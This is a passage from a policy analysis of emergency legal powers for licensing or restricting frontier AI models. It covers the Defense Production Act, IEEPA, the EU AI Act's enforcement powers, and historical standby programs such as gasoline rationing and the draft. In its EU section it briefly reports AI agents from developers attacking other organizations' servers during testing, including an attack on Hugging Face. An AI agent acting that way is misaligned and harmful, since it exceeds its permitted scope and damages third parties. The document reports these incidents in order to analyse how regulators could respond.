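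Title I of the Act contains two stronger powers. Under the priorities power, the government can give a contract a priority rating, and the company must then fill it before any unrated orders. Under the allocations power, the President can decide how to distribute "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense.

Bullock and colleagues outlined two ways to build a partial licensing system from Title I. Commerce could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. Or it could order companies that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of frontier models. Northlake might then have to spend months on government cyber defense contracts before returning to its own training run.

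The chip method has the better legal basis, but it would leave large gaps. Before controlling how a material circulates in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might pass this test, but a finished model almost certainly wouldn't, because a developer can copy its weights at very little cost, and the government fears that too many people will have it. The government might therefore be able to regulate training by controlling chips, but it could hardly regulate release this way. A company that already owned enough chips wouldn't need an allocation, so the government would have to claim control over existing data centers as "facilities".

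No administration has used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps because of doubts about its scope. The government used the priorities power during the Covid pandemic to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies faster. In 2026 the administration also used the Act to raise output, invoking it in June to expand munitions production (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and in October to increase fuel refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A license requirement for training or releasing a model, by contrast, mainly lets the government refuse permission, and Title I does not mention such a license.

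The government could still argue from the Act's definition of national defense, which Congress has repeatedly widened and which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Under official guidance, agencies can use the Title I powers to guard against terrorism and cyberattacks. A judge might accept an order that gave defense laboratories priority access to chips. An order that withheld chips from Northlake until it passed a biological weapons test would be harder to defend, because the purpose would be to control what Northlake made with them.

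### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic if it didn't drop its limits on military use of Claude. He also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a danger to it. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and the Pentagon applied the label.

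No court therefore had to decide whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejected. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its usage limits was a product it didn't make, since current regulations let a company turn down a rated order for something it doesn't supply. But Bullock and colleagues point out that this exception comes from the regulations, not the Act, so a president might override it by executive order. James Baker, a scholar they cite, thought it unclear whether the Act itself lets the government demand goods a company doesn't ordinarily provide.

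Hegseth's threat to use the Act is weak evidence that the Act could support licensing, because he wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Four months later, when the government wanted to restrict Claude, it used export law.

### A standby law with an expiry date

The Defense Production Act is itself standby law, and Congress has had to keep renewing it. In 1953 Congress let four of the original seven titles expire, including the one that authorized requisitioning property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It has renewed the rest at least 53 times since 1950. But it missed the October 1990 deadline, and the Act remained lapsed throughout the Gulf War, until August 1991.

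The Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during that gap. Congress then extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

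A stopgap spending law set the current expiry date of December 11, 2026. The date appears in the law's August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the law on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. On December 3, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to March 31. Unless Congress extends the Defense Production Act in that law or another, the government will lose both the information power and the Title I powers.

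The DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend the DPA to 2031 and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is modest because the President declares national emergencies himself, but he would have to declare one publicly before using Title I to favor government AI contracts.

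The power to approve voluntary agreements between companies continues even if the rest of the Act expires, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Companies that follow an agreement the President has approved gain a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to adopt common safety standards or limit how fast their training runs grow, which they think could amount to a voluntary pseudo-licensing regime. But a developer could refuse to join, and an agreement might take a long time to arrange. The munitions order of June 2026 relied on the same power, and the Pentagon official in charge said he had been working on an agreement since around the previous September.

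The Act could help more with staffing. It lets agencies hire outside the competitive civil service at higher pay and keep a reserve of trained outsiders to fill government posts in an emergency. Britain's wartime ministries drew on a similar register of academics. But the American reserve had no active units in 2024, so an office that needed model evaluators within weeks could not get them from it. The Modernization Act would open the reserve to "private persons with unique expertise", which could include AI researchers.

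### Emergency powers over foreign dealings

The President must declare a national emergency before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under the National Emergencies Act, he can do so without a prior vote in Congress, but he must publish the proclamation and name the powers he intends to use. The emergency lasts a year unless he renews it. IEEPA covers only threats to national security, foreign policy or the economy that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. It lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

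The President may not need to declare a new emergency. Biden's 2023 order relied on one that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Under the same emergency, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who might be training a model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal drew much less opposition than the reporting duty for American developers. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to the President's greater authority over foreigners and partly to both parties' agreement on keeping advanced AI from China.

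IEEPA could support a partial license. A foreign developer might have to meet safety requirements before selling subscriptions in the United States, and an American developer might have to pass an evaluation before selling them abroad. This would be a powerful restriction on a company with customers in many countries. A company that couldn't screen out foreigners might have to shut out everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

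Both the threat and the transaction must have a foreign connection. An attempt by Chinese spies to steal Northlake's weights might justify declaring an emergency, but the President could still regulate only transactions that involved a foreign interest. Northlake's training run in Texas, with American staff on chips it already owned, might not involve one. The government could look for foreign investors or suppliers, but a rule based on them would miss any developer that had none.

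IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Bullock and colleagues thought it uncertain whether the exemption would cover sending model weights abroad. Weights are long lists of numbers that people don't read, so the government has a reasonable case for regulating them. Regulating a chatbot's answers would be harder to justify because they are ordinary text.

The closest precedent is the attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump tried to ban it under IEEPA in 2020, but two federal judges blocked the restrictions, largely because IEEPA exempts informational materials. The first ruling came hours before new downloads were due to stop. In April 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed specifically at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The government could use IEEPA immediately, but it needed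 a new law to win in court.

### Other ways to reach domestic developers

The President could use federal contracts to reach some of the companies that IEEPA does not cover. He can set conditions for government purchasing if they have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency, a test that courts apply leniently. He could require every AI contractor to have its largest models reviewed before release. Bullock and colleagues thought he could also forbid contractors from doing business with developers that refused the same review. They called this novel and aggressive but expected it to survive in court. A developer could still avoid the conditions by giving up federal contracts and any customers that held them.

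The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might do something similar company by company. It has sued businesses over poor data security and settled most of the cases on terms that included outside audits. In some privacy cases, it made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. But it would have to show that careless AI development was an unfair or deceptive practice. Bullock and colleagues considered this a possible stopgap but saw little sign that the agency wanted to take on the role.

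### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports. The majority reasoned that regulating imports does not include taxing them, and that the statute never mentions tariffs or duties.

Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires more than a plausible reading of a statute to support a power of great economic and political importance. Judges are especially suspicious when an official claims a sweeping power under an old law that nobody has used that way before. In 2021 the Court ended a national ban on evictions that health officials had based on a 1944 law on the spread of disease. In 2023 it rejected the cancellation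 of about $430 billion in student debt under a law that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency.

A general license to train or release frontier models would very likely count as a major question. It would give officials control over the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. The government would have to find that authority in a 1950 power to allocate scarce goods, last used during the Cold War. Opponents would also cite the many AI bills before Congress as evidence that Congress had not yet decided the matter. Section 705 is less vulnerable to this challenge because Congress wrote it to let the government collect information.

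The tariff ruling is less of an obstacle to licensing foreign dealings. IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it lists "licenses" among the means a President may use, and the Treasury has issued licenses under sanctions programs for decades. An order requiring Northlake to get a license before serving customers in a named hostile country would be a fairly ordinary use of the statute. The legal argument for such an order weakens as the order covers more countries, and it fails for Northlake's American customers.

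### The case for deference

The government's best answer is that courts should read security statutes broadly. Justice Kavanaugh argued in his dissent in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad discretion there. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected such an exception. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case, so the Court has no majority view on the point. A broad reading also has support from 1981, when the Court upheld President Carter's use of IEEPA to cancel court orders against frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran.

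Judicial deference would help the government most in defending a brief order against foreign access, where judges know little and a mistake could be grave. It has not protected presidents who used emergencies to take over domestic industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The Court ruled against Truman within two months of the seizure.

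A power that eventually fails in court can still work for a while. The tariffs lasted for more than a year and the eviction ban for almost a year, though the TikTok restrictions never took effect. A president who needed only a few months might take the risk. But unlike an importer, who can get a tariff refunded, a developer couldn't recover a year in which its rivals kept training, so developers would ask for an immediate injunction. If a judge granted one during the emergency, the government would have to ask Congress for a law.

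| Power | Trigger | What it could compel | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information | the President's judgment that he needs the information | reports on training, weights and test results | gives no authority to stop a model; open-ended reporting is unusual |
| Defense Production Act, priorities | a national defense need for the contract | government orders ahead of other work | exists to obtain goods, not to block them |
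| Defense Production Act, allocations | findings of scarcity and defense need | safety conditions on access to chips | no use since the Cold War; a major question if it becomes a general license |
| IEEPA | a declared emergency with a substantial foreign source | evaluation before sales to foreigners or by foreign developers | doesn't cover purely domestic activity; exempts informational materials |

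## The EU AI Act: powers enacted early and switched on by date

An American president would have to interpret older statutes broadly to license AI models, but the European Union wrote a new statute for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a dangerous model off the market. When legislators passed the Act, they set August 2, 2026 as the first day the Commission could use that power.

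### From proposal to power

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. That draft had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Legislators worked out the rules for the most powerful ones only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, the Council of member governments approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on August 1.

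Parts of the Act then took effect on different dates. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. Developers did not need permission to release a model, so the delay in enforcement did not hold up any releases.

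Before the duties began, the Commission published guidelines on who must comply and a template for summarizing training data, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, took a very cooperative approach before August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office.

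Even so, the procedural rules were late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which explains how officials get access to a model and conduct a case that may end in a fine, dates from July 20, 2026, 13 days before the powers began. It took effect on August 10, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

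### What the Commission may do to a model

The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Commission's examples of these risks include biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

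| What the Commission may do | Legal basis | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Article 91 | no suspicion of a breach |
| Evaluate the model | Article 92 | too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require compliance with the basic duties | Article 93(1)(a) | a judgment that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | Article 93(1)(b) | an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk |
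| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Article 93(1)(c) | a judgment that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose a fine | Article 101 | an intentional or negligent breach, after the developer has had a chance to reply |

Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer, sells a model in Europe that officials suspect can help someone design a pathogen. The officials would probably start by requesting the model's test results. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

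If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Article 92 also lets it evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under the procedural regulation, Northlake may have to give examiners the model's weights and as much access as its own employees have, and switch off any logging of what the examiners do. The Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint one without a new selection procedure, which saves time in an emergency.

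The next step is a measure under Article 93. The power to require compliance in paragraph 1(a) covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission therefore has to evaluate the model before it can make Northlake reduce the pathogen risk. Yet the clause on withdrawal and recall in the European Commission's *Article 93* does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harshest measure than for a milder one. Northlake would argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence, and EU courts, which require public measures to be proportionate, might well agree.

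Article 93 uses the word "requesting" for these measures, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining Northlake, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can't exceed 50 pages. Northlake could challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

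The Commission can also settle with Northlake. If the company offers commitments in a "structured dialogue" with officials to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Commerce Secretary Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic in a similar way in June 2026, but he first had to impose a license requirement of doubtful legality.

### Intervention after release

These rules do not require developers to get a license. A developer that expects its model to cross the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can release the model without waiting for approval, as it could under the American emergency-order bills.

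Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the law more strictly on December 1. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports her saying that developers may not continue to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models contains a similar commitment, but under the code the developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission may disagree later, usually once the model is in use.

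Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation comes closer to a power to stop a launch. Before opening a formal case or finishing an evaluation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

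A court might strike down that order. The European Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Northlake could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is much more than a procedural detail. In EU competition law, the legislators themselves gave the Commission its power to order interim measures. If the AI Act's legislators had done the same in 2024, developers would have fewer grounds to challenge such an order.

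### Changing the threshold without a new law

The Act as adopted presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that changes part of a statute without a new vote on the statute. It can raise or lower the threshold, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs.

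Parliament and the Council keep some control under Article 97. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the act from taking effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. The delegation runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

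The EU's treaties also allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission could use its delegated powers to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would bring many more companies under the rules. It could hardly use them to introduce a license, because requiring approval before release would change an essential part of the Act. That would require new legislation.

A delegated act would be too slow for a single dangerous model, but the Commission can more quickly designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The model that Northlake planned under the 2024 bill, with 5 × 10^24 operations, would fall below the threshold. If it turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the Commission could still bring it under the stricter rules without changing them for everyone else.

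### The first four months of enforcement

On August 24, 2026, 22 days after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

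It is debatable how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the heading was "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. The rules for general-purpose models look stricter, because Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information and Article 101 lets the Commission fine one that doesn't. A company that ignored the letter because of its heading would be taking a considerable risk.

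In September, after more news about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 14, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organizations, and that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies had voluntarily supplied were insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without verifying it.

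The word "investigating" may have been too strong. On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that information requests always came first and that opening investigations was also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still had no overall picture.

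By early December the Commission had not announced an order to correct, restrict or withdraw any model. It sent its questions about the incidents 96 days after its powers began, whereas Lutnick's letter took Claude off the market within hours. The cases are not fully comparable, because Lutnick acted on a suspected danger in a model on sale, while the European cases concern attacks during testing. Still, they show that a regulator with powers in force and an office to use them can spend months on correspondence.

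The Act also may not cover the testing. According to Constantin, lawyers told reporters that the incidents fall under its exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in "real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent that got onto another company's servers was in real world conditions. The developers would answer that they never meant to test it there. The exemption is a weaker defense for any model that was already on sale when it was tested. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, so drafters on both continents seem to have assumed that a model becomes dangerous when customers get it.

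### The date that moved

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, show how a start date can slip. The rules require a check that the system meets the legal requirements, which is the Act's closest equivalent to approval before sale. Developers often do this check themselves, but for some systems an outside body must do it. Most of the rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, the same day as the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready.

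In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Omnibus. As Lawfare explains, the proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready, but no later than December 2027. The Commission would have decided when they were ready. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and set fixed dates instead: December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

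The Commission published the first of the standards, on quality management, in the EU's official journal only toward the end of 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Companies need guidance on several other subjects too. An event trigger would therefore have kept the high-risk rules from starting too early, and no amendment would have been needed. But companies help to write the standards, so those that disliked the rules would have had a reason to work slowly. Setting a latest start date limits how much they can gain by delaying.

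A fixed date avoids arguments over whether a triggering event has happened. An office can hire staff in time for it, and developers know when they must comply. Legislators can still postpone the date, but they have to pass an amendment, which took about eight months in this case. Opponents of an American trigger law could instead ask a court to rule that the trigger had not occurred. Industry pressure did not delay everything, since the Omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models on schedule.

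A fixed date is a weak trigger because it isn't tied to the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission gained its powers. If the attack had come a year earlier, the Commission would have had to either wait more than a year before it could demand an answer or ask legislators to bring the date forward. A clause allowing the Commission to start early after a serious incident would have covered that case, but it would also have led to a dispute over what counts as serious.

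In a licensing law, a fixed date suits the preparatory work better than the duty to hold a license, because an office that hires examiners and writes rules a year early does little harm. Legislators could therefore start the office on a fixed date, without waiting for an early warning, and make only the licensing duty depend on evidence of danger and the office being ready. They would still need to say what happens if the danger comes before the office is ready. An interim order like the one in Article 5(3) could cover that case if the statute provided for it.

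## Keeping the machinery ready: gasoline rationing plans and the military draft

If an AI licensing office starts work years before anyone needs a license, someone has to keep it going until then. Two American programs show how hard that is. In the 1970s the government wrote a detailed plan to ration gasoline and printed billions of coupons, then let the preparations decay. The government has also kept an agency ready to run a military draft, although it last drafted anyone in 1973. That agency has survived on a small annual budget, but it estimates that it would still need many months to deliver its first recruits.

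### Congress orders a rationing plan and rejects it

Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975, two years after an Arab oil embargo had caused fuel shortages. The Act required the President to submit a standby plan for rationing gasoline. In July of that year, the House had voted 231 to 155 against Representative Frank Horton's proposal to let a plan take effect unless one chamber rejected it, according to *94th Congress > House > Vote 302* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. A plan would therefore need the approval of both chambers.

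Under an early version of the gasoline rationing plan, written by the Federal Energy Administration (a predecessor of the Energy Department), the government would issue coupons and credits called ration rights. Before rationing could start, the President would have to ask Congress, and either chamber could refuse. Rationing could last at most nine months.

President Jimmy Carter sent Congress his own plan on March 1, 1979, more than three years after the Act. Officials had considered over 1,100 public comments, according to his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Plan* (1979). Members of both chambers complained that the plan treated some states unfairly. Carter sent an amendment on May 7 and a substitute for it the next day, according to his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress* (1979).

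The Senate then approved the plan 58 to 39. Vote counters expected it to pass the House narrowly, the New Zealand press agency NZPA reported in *Senate passes ration plan*. In his *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* (1979), Carter asked the House to put the national interest "above narrower interests". On May 10 the House rejected the plan 246 to 159 (Voteview).

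The plan probably failed because it was so complete. Members could work out what their own states would receive while the shortage that would justify rationing was still hypothetical. British planners in the 1930s avoided this problem by keeping their regulations hidden until the crisis. If a set of AI licensing rules were finished in advance, each developer could likewise see what it stood to lose long before the public saw a reason for the rules.

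### A second plan and 4.8 billion coupons

Congress tried again with the *Emergency Energy Conservation Act of 1979* (1979), which Carter signed on November 5. The President could ration gasoline only if supplies fell 20 percent short for at least 30 days, and this trigger was one of the main points of dispute. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed 15 percent, arguing that under the higher figure the President would have no authority "until a truly catastrophic situation prevailed". The House rejected his amendment by 330 votes to 92, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Gasoline Rationing* (1979).

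The House also voted 234 to 189 to give either chamber one chance to stop the President from putting a plan into effect (Voteview). Congress couldn't give one chamber that power in an AI law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber cannot overrule the executive.

The Act required the President to report on what officials had done to prepare for rationing, what remained and how much it would cost. In March 1980 the Energy Department's CFO Gasoline Rationing Task Force was still assessing how to reach "90-day readiness". Its memo, *Gasoline Rationing Presentation Feasibility, Cost, and Schedule* (1980), identified a basic difficulty, which was that issuing coupons would in effect create a new form of money and redistribute income, because vehicle owners could sell their right to buy gasoline at a controlled price. The government would have to deliver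 the coupons safely to millions of people and guard against theft, a much larger task than writing the rules.

The Department of Energy published the new plan as a final rule in June, under the title *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan*. This time the plan would stand unless Congress disapproved it by July 30. On July 29 the House Commerce Committee rejected a move to block it by 22 votes to 20, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). The deadline passed without disapproval, so the President had his standby authority, nearly five years after Congress first asked for a plan.

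The change in procedure may well have decided the outcome. In 1979 supporters needed a majority in each chamber by a deadline, while in 1980 opponents had to act in time to stop the plan. The plan had also changed, so comparing the two votes doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure. Still, a standby AI law could use the 1980 procedure, with the agency's draft rules taking effect unless Congress passed a law to stop them. A divided Congress would then leave the rules in place.

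The government printed 4.8 billion coupons but never used the plan. Reason's *Viewpoint* described, with the relish of a libertarian magazine, how the coupons were stored during the oil glut that followed. All 2,000 tons were in huts at an Army depot in Pueblo, Colorado. The paper had deteriorated, the metal straps around the bundles had broken, and several million coupons were unaccounted for. If the stored coupons were unusable, the government would have had to print new ones before rationing could start, and the missing ones might have turned up in circulation.

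### Reagan's veto

In 1982 Congress tried to give the President another kind of standby power over fuel. The Standby Petroleum Allocation Act would have required him to write a regulation in advance for distributing oil products in a severe shortage. He would also have had to hold public hearings around the country and send the regulation to Congress, according to a summary by Voteview. The Senate adopted the final text by 86 votes to 7 on March 2 (Voteview), and the House also adopted it.

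President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill on March 20. In his message (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted that the country had to prepare for interruptions in supply but objected to the assumption that federal control of supplies and prices would produce an orderly response. He wrote that earlier attempts had "actually harmed our citizens and economy". Another argument for the veto is that a company has less reason to store fuel if it expects the government to share it out in a shortage. A standby licensing law could also change behavior before it took effect, because developers might hurry to release models while they didn't need permission.

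The case for the bill is that in a severe shortage the public would probably demand that someone distribute the fuel, and officials without a plan would then write the rules in a hurry. The bill would have them write the rules beforehand, after public hearings and with time to correct mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same argument for writing emergency AI powers into law before a president needs them.

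On March 24 the Senate voted 58 to 36 to override the veto, five votes short of the two thirds it needed (Voteview). Support had fallen by 28 votes in 22 days. The oil market hadn't changed much in that time, so party loyalty is the more likely explanation. Reagan thanked five senators for their "teamwork and personal leadership" and called the market one of the country's best lines of defense (Reagan Library).

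His administration still prepared for shortages, but by stockpiling oil instead of relying on legal powers. In August Reagan pointed to the fast growth of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock (Reagan Library). The reserve was easier to support than rationing because it gave officials no power over what anyone could buy. A government laboratory that tests AI models only when their developers cooperate has a similar advantage.

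### What the draft agency keeps running

The Selective Service System is the federal agency that would run a military draft. Nearly all men in the United States must register with it between the ages of 18 and 25. At the end of 2025, 14.9 million men were registered, or 78.7 percent of those eligible, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026). Its budget for the 2025 fiscal year was $31.3 million, about $2.10 per registered man. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), the agency requests $32.3 million and plans for 101 full-time civilian staff.

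The agency also maintains less visible parts of the draft system in peacetime. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Should Reevaluate Requirements for the Selective Service System* (2012) that about 11,000 unpaid volunteers had trained for boards that would decide which men could postpone or avoid service, for example because their families depended on them. The agency had also arranged with civilian organizations to find work for up to 30,000 conscientious objectors. Part-time directors represent it in the states and territories, but 10 of the 56 posts were vacant at the end of 2025, including the one in Texas, which has more registered men than any other state.

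The government cannot draft anyone unless Congress and the President first enact a law authorizing inductions, the formal entry of draftees into the armed forces. Congress also bars the Selective Service System from spending its budget on inductions. Congress can therefore fund the agency's preparations every year without authorizing a draft.

A separate plan, the Health Care Personnel Delivery System, covers health workers. As the Pentagon described it in 1994, the government would register up to 3.5 million people in more than 60 specialties after a mobilization began. Congress would also have to authorize inductions before any of them could be called up. Unlike the list of young men, this register would not exist until the emergency, so officials would have to find specialists and check their qualifications when they were already short of time. An AI licensing office that waited for a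 crisis to look for examiners would have the same problem.

### How long the first call-up would take

After the draft ended, the government reduced the Selective Service System to a small core, with a budget of $6.3 million for the 1977 fiscal year. The agency said this was enough to meet the Pentagon's requirements at the time, according to GAO's *What Are the Capabilities of the Selective Service System?*. The Pentagon then asked for 100,000 draftees within 60 days of a mobilization, and the agency thought it would need 125 days. In October 1978 the agency took part in a Pentagon mobilization exercise for the first time, but GAO objected that it tested procedures for the slower schedule. The agency had stopped registering men in peacetime and planned to register them all in an emergency. In 1979 GAO doubted that this plan would ever work and recommended peacetime registration, which resumed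 in 1980.

The Pentagon said it needed 650,000 draftees within 180 days, but GAO's *Actions To Improve Parts of the Military Manpower Mobilization System Are Underway* (1980) found no calculations to support the number. In 1994 the Pentagon extended the deadline for the first draftees from 13 days to 193, and for the first 100,000 from 30 days to 210. It had not reexamined those targets when GAO looked again in 2012.

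The agency has twice estimated how long it would need if Congress cut it back. GAO's *Selective Service* (1997) gives the 1997 figures. In "deep standby", the agency keeps only a core staff and dismisses its boards.

| Year of estimate | Condition of the agency | Days until the first draftees |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | as it then was | 193 |
| 1997 | registration suspended, most other parts kept | 217 |
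| 1997 | deep standby, registration suspended | 374 |
| 2012 | as it then was | 285 |
| 2012 | deep standby, registration kept | 830 |
| 2012 | abolished | 920 |

Suspending registration in 1997 would have delayed a draft by 24 days. Dismissing the boards and much of the staff as well would have added another 157 days. In 2012 the agency expected a delay of 545 days if it kept the register but gave up the boards, the part-time officers and the regional offices to save $6.6 million a year. The register is apparently the easiest part to rebuild, because replacing people means the agency has to recruit them, train them and find them somewhere to work.

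The agency made these estimates itself and had an interest in showing that cuts would be harmful. In 2012 its officials admitted that the figures were only loosely based on mobilization plans, which were out of date. The steep rise between the two years therefore proves little. In both sets of estimates, however, losing trained people causes more delay than losing the register.

In 2012, even the intact agency expected to miss its target by 92 days, because staff cuts had left too few people to open offices around the country. It would have needed about $465 million to hire staff for a draft, 19 times the annual budget it was then requesting. Standby funding paid for a small core that could expand, and Congress would have had to fund the rest during the emergency.

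After years without a full mobilization exercise, the agency later ran a trial lottery and checked how it would send out induction notices. The Selective Service System then declared itself "fully capable" in its *Annual Report FY2019* (2020). The trials covered the lottery and the notices, which are easier to arrange than thousands of hearings before local boards. The agency's *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) sets a goal of four exercises a year, with the Army War College among the outside evaluators. The agency aims to be rated "Trained" or better in 75 percent of them in 2026 and 90 percent by 2028.

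### The unfinished switch to automatic registration

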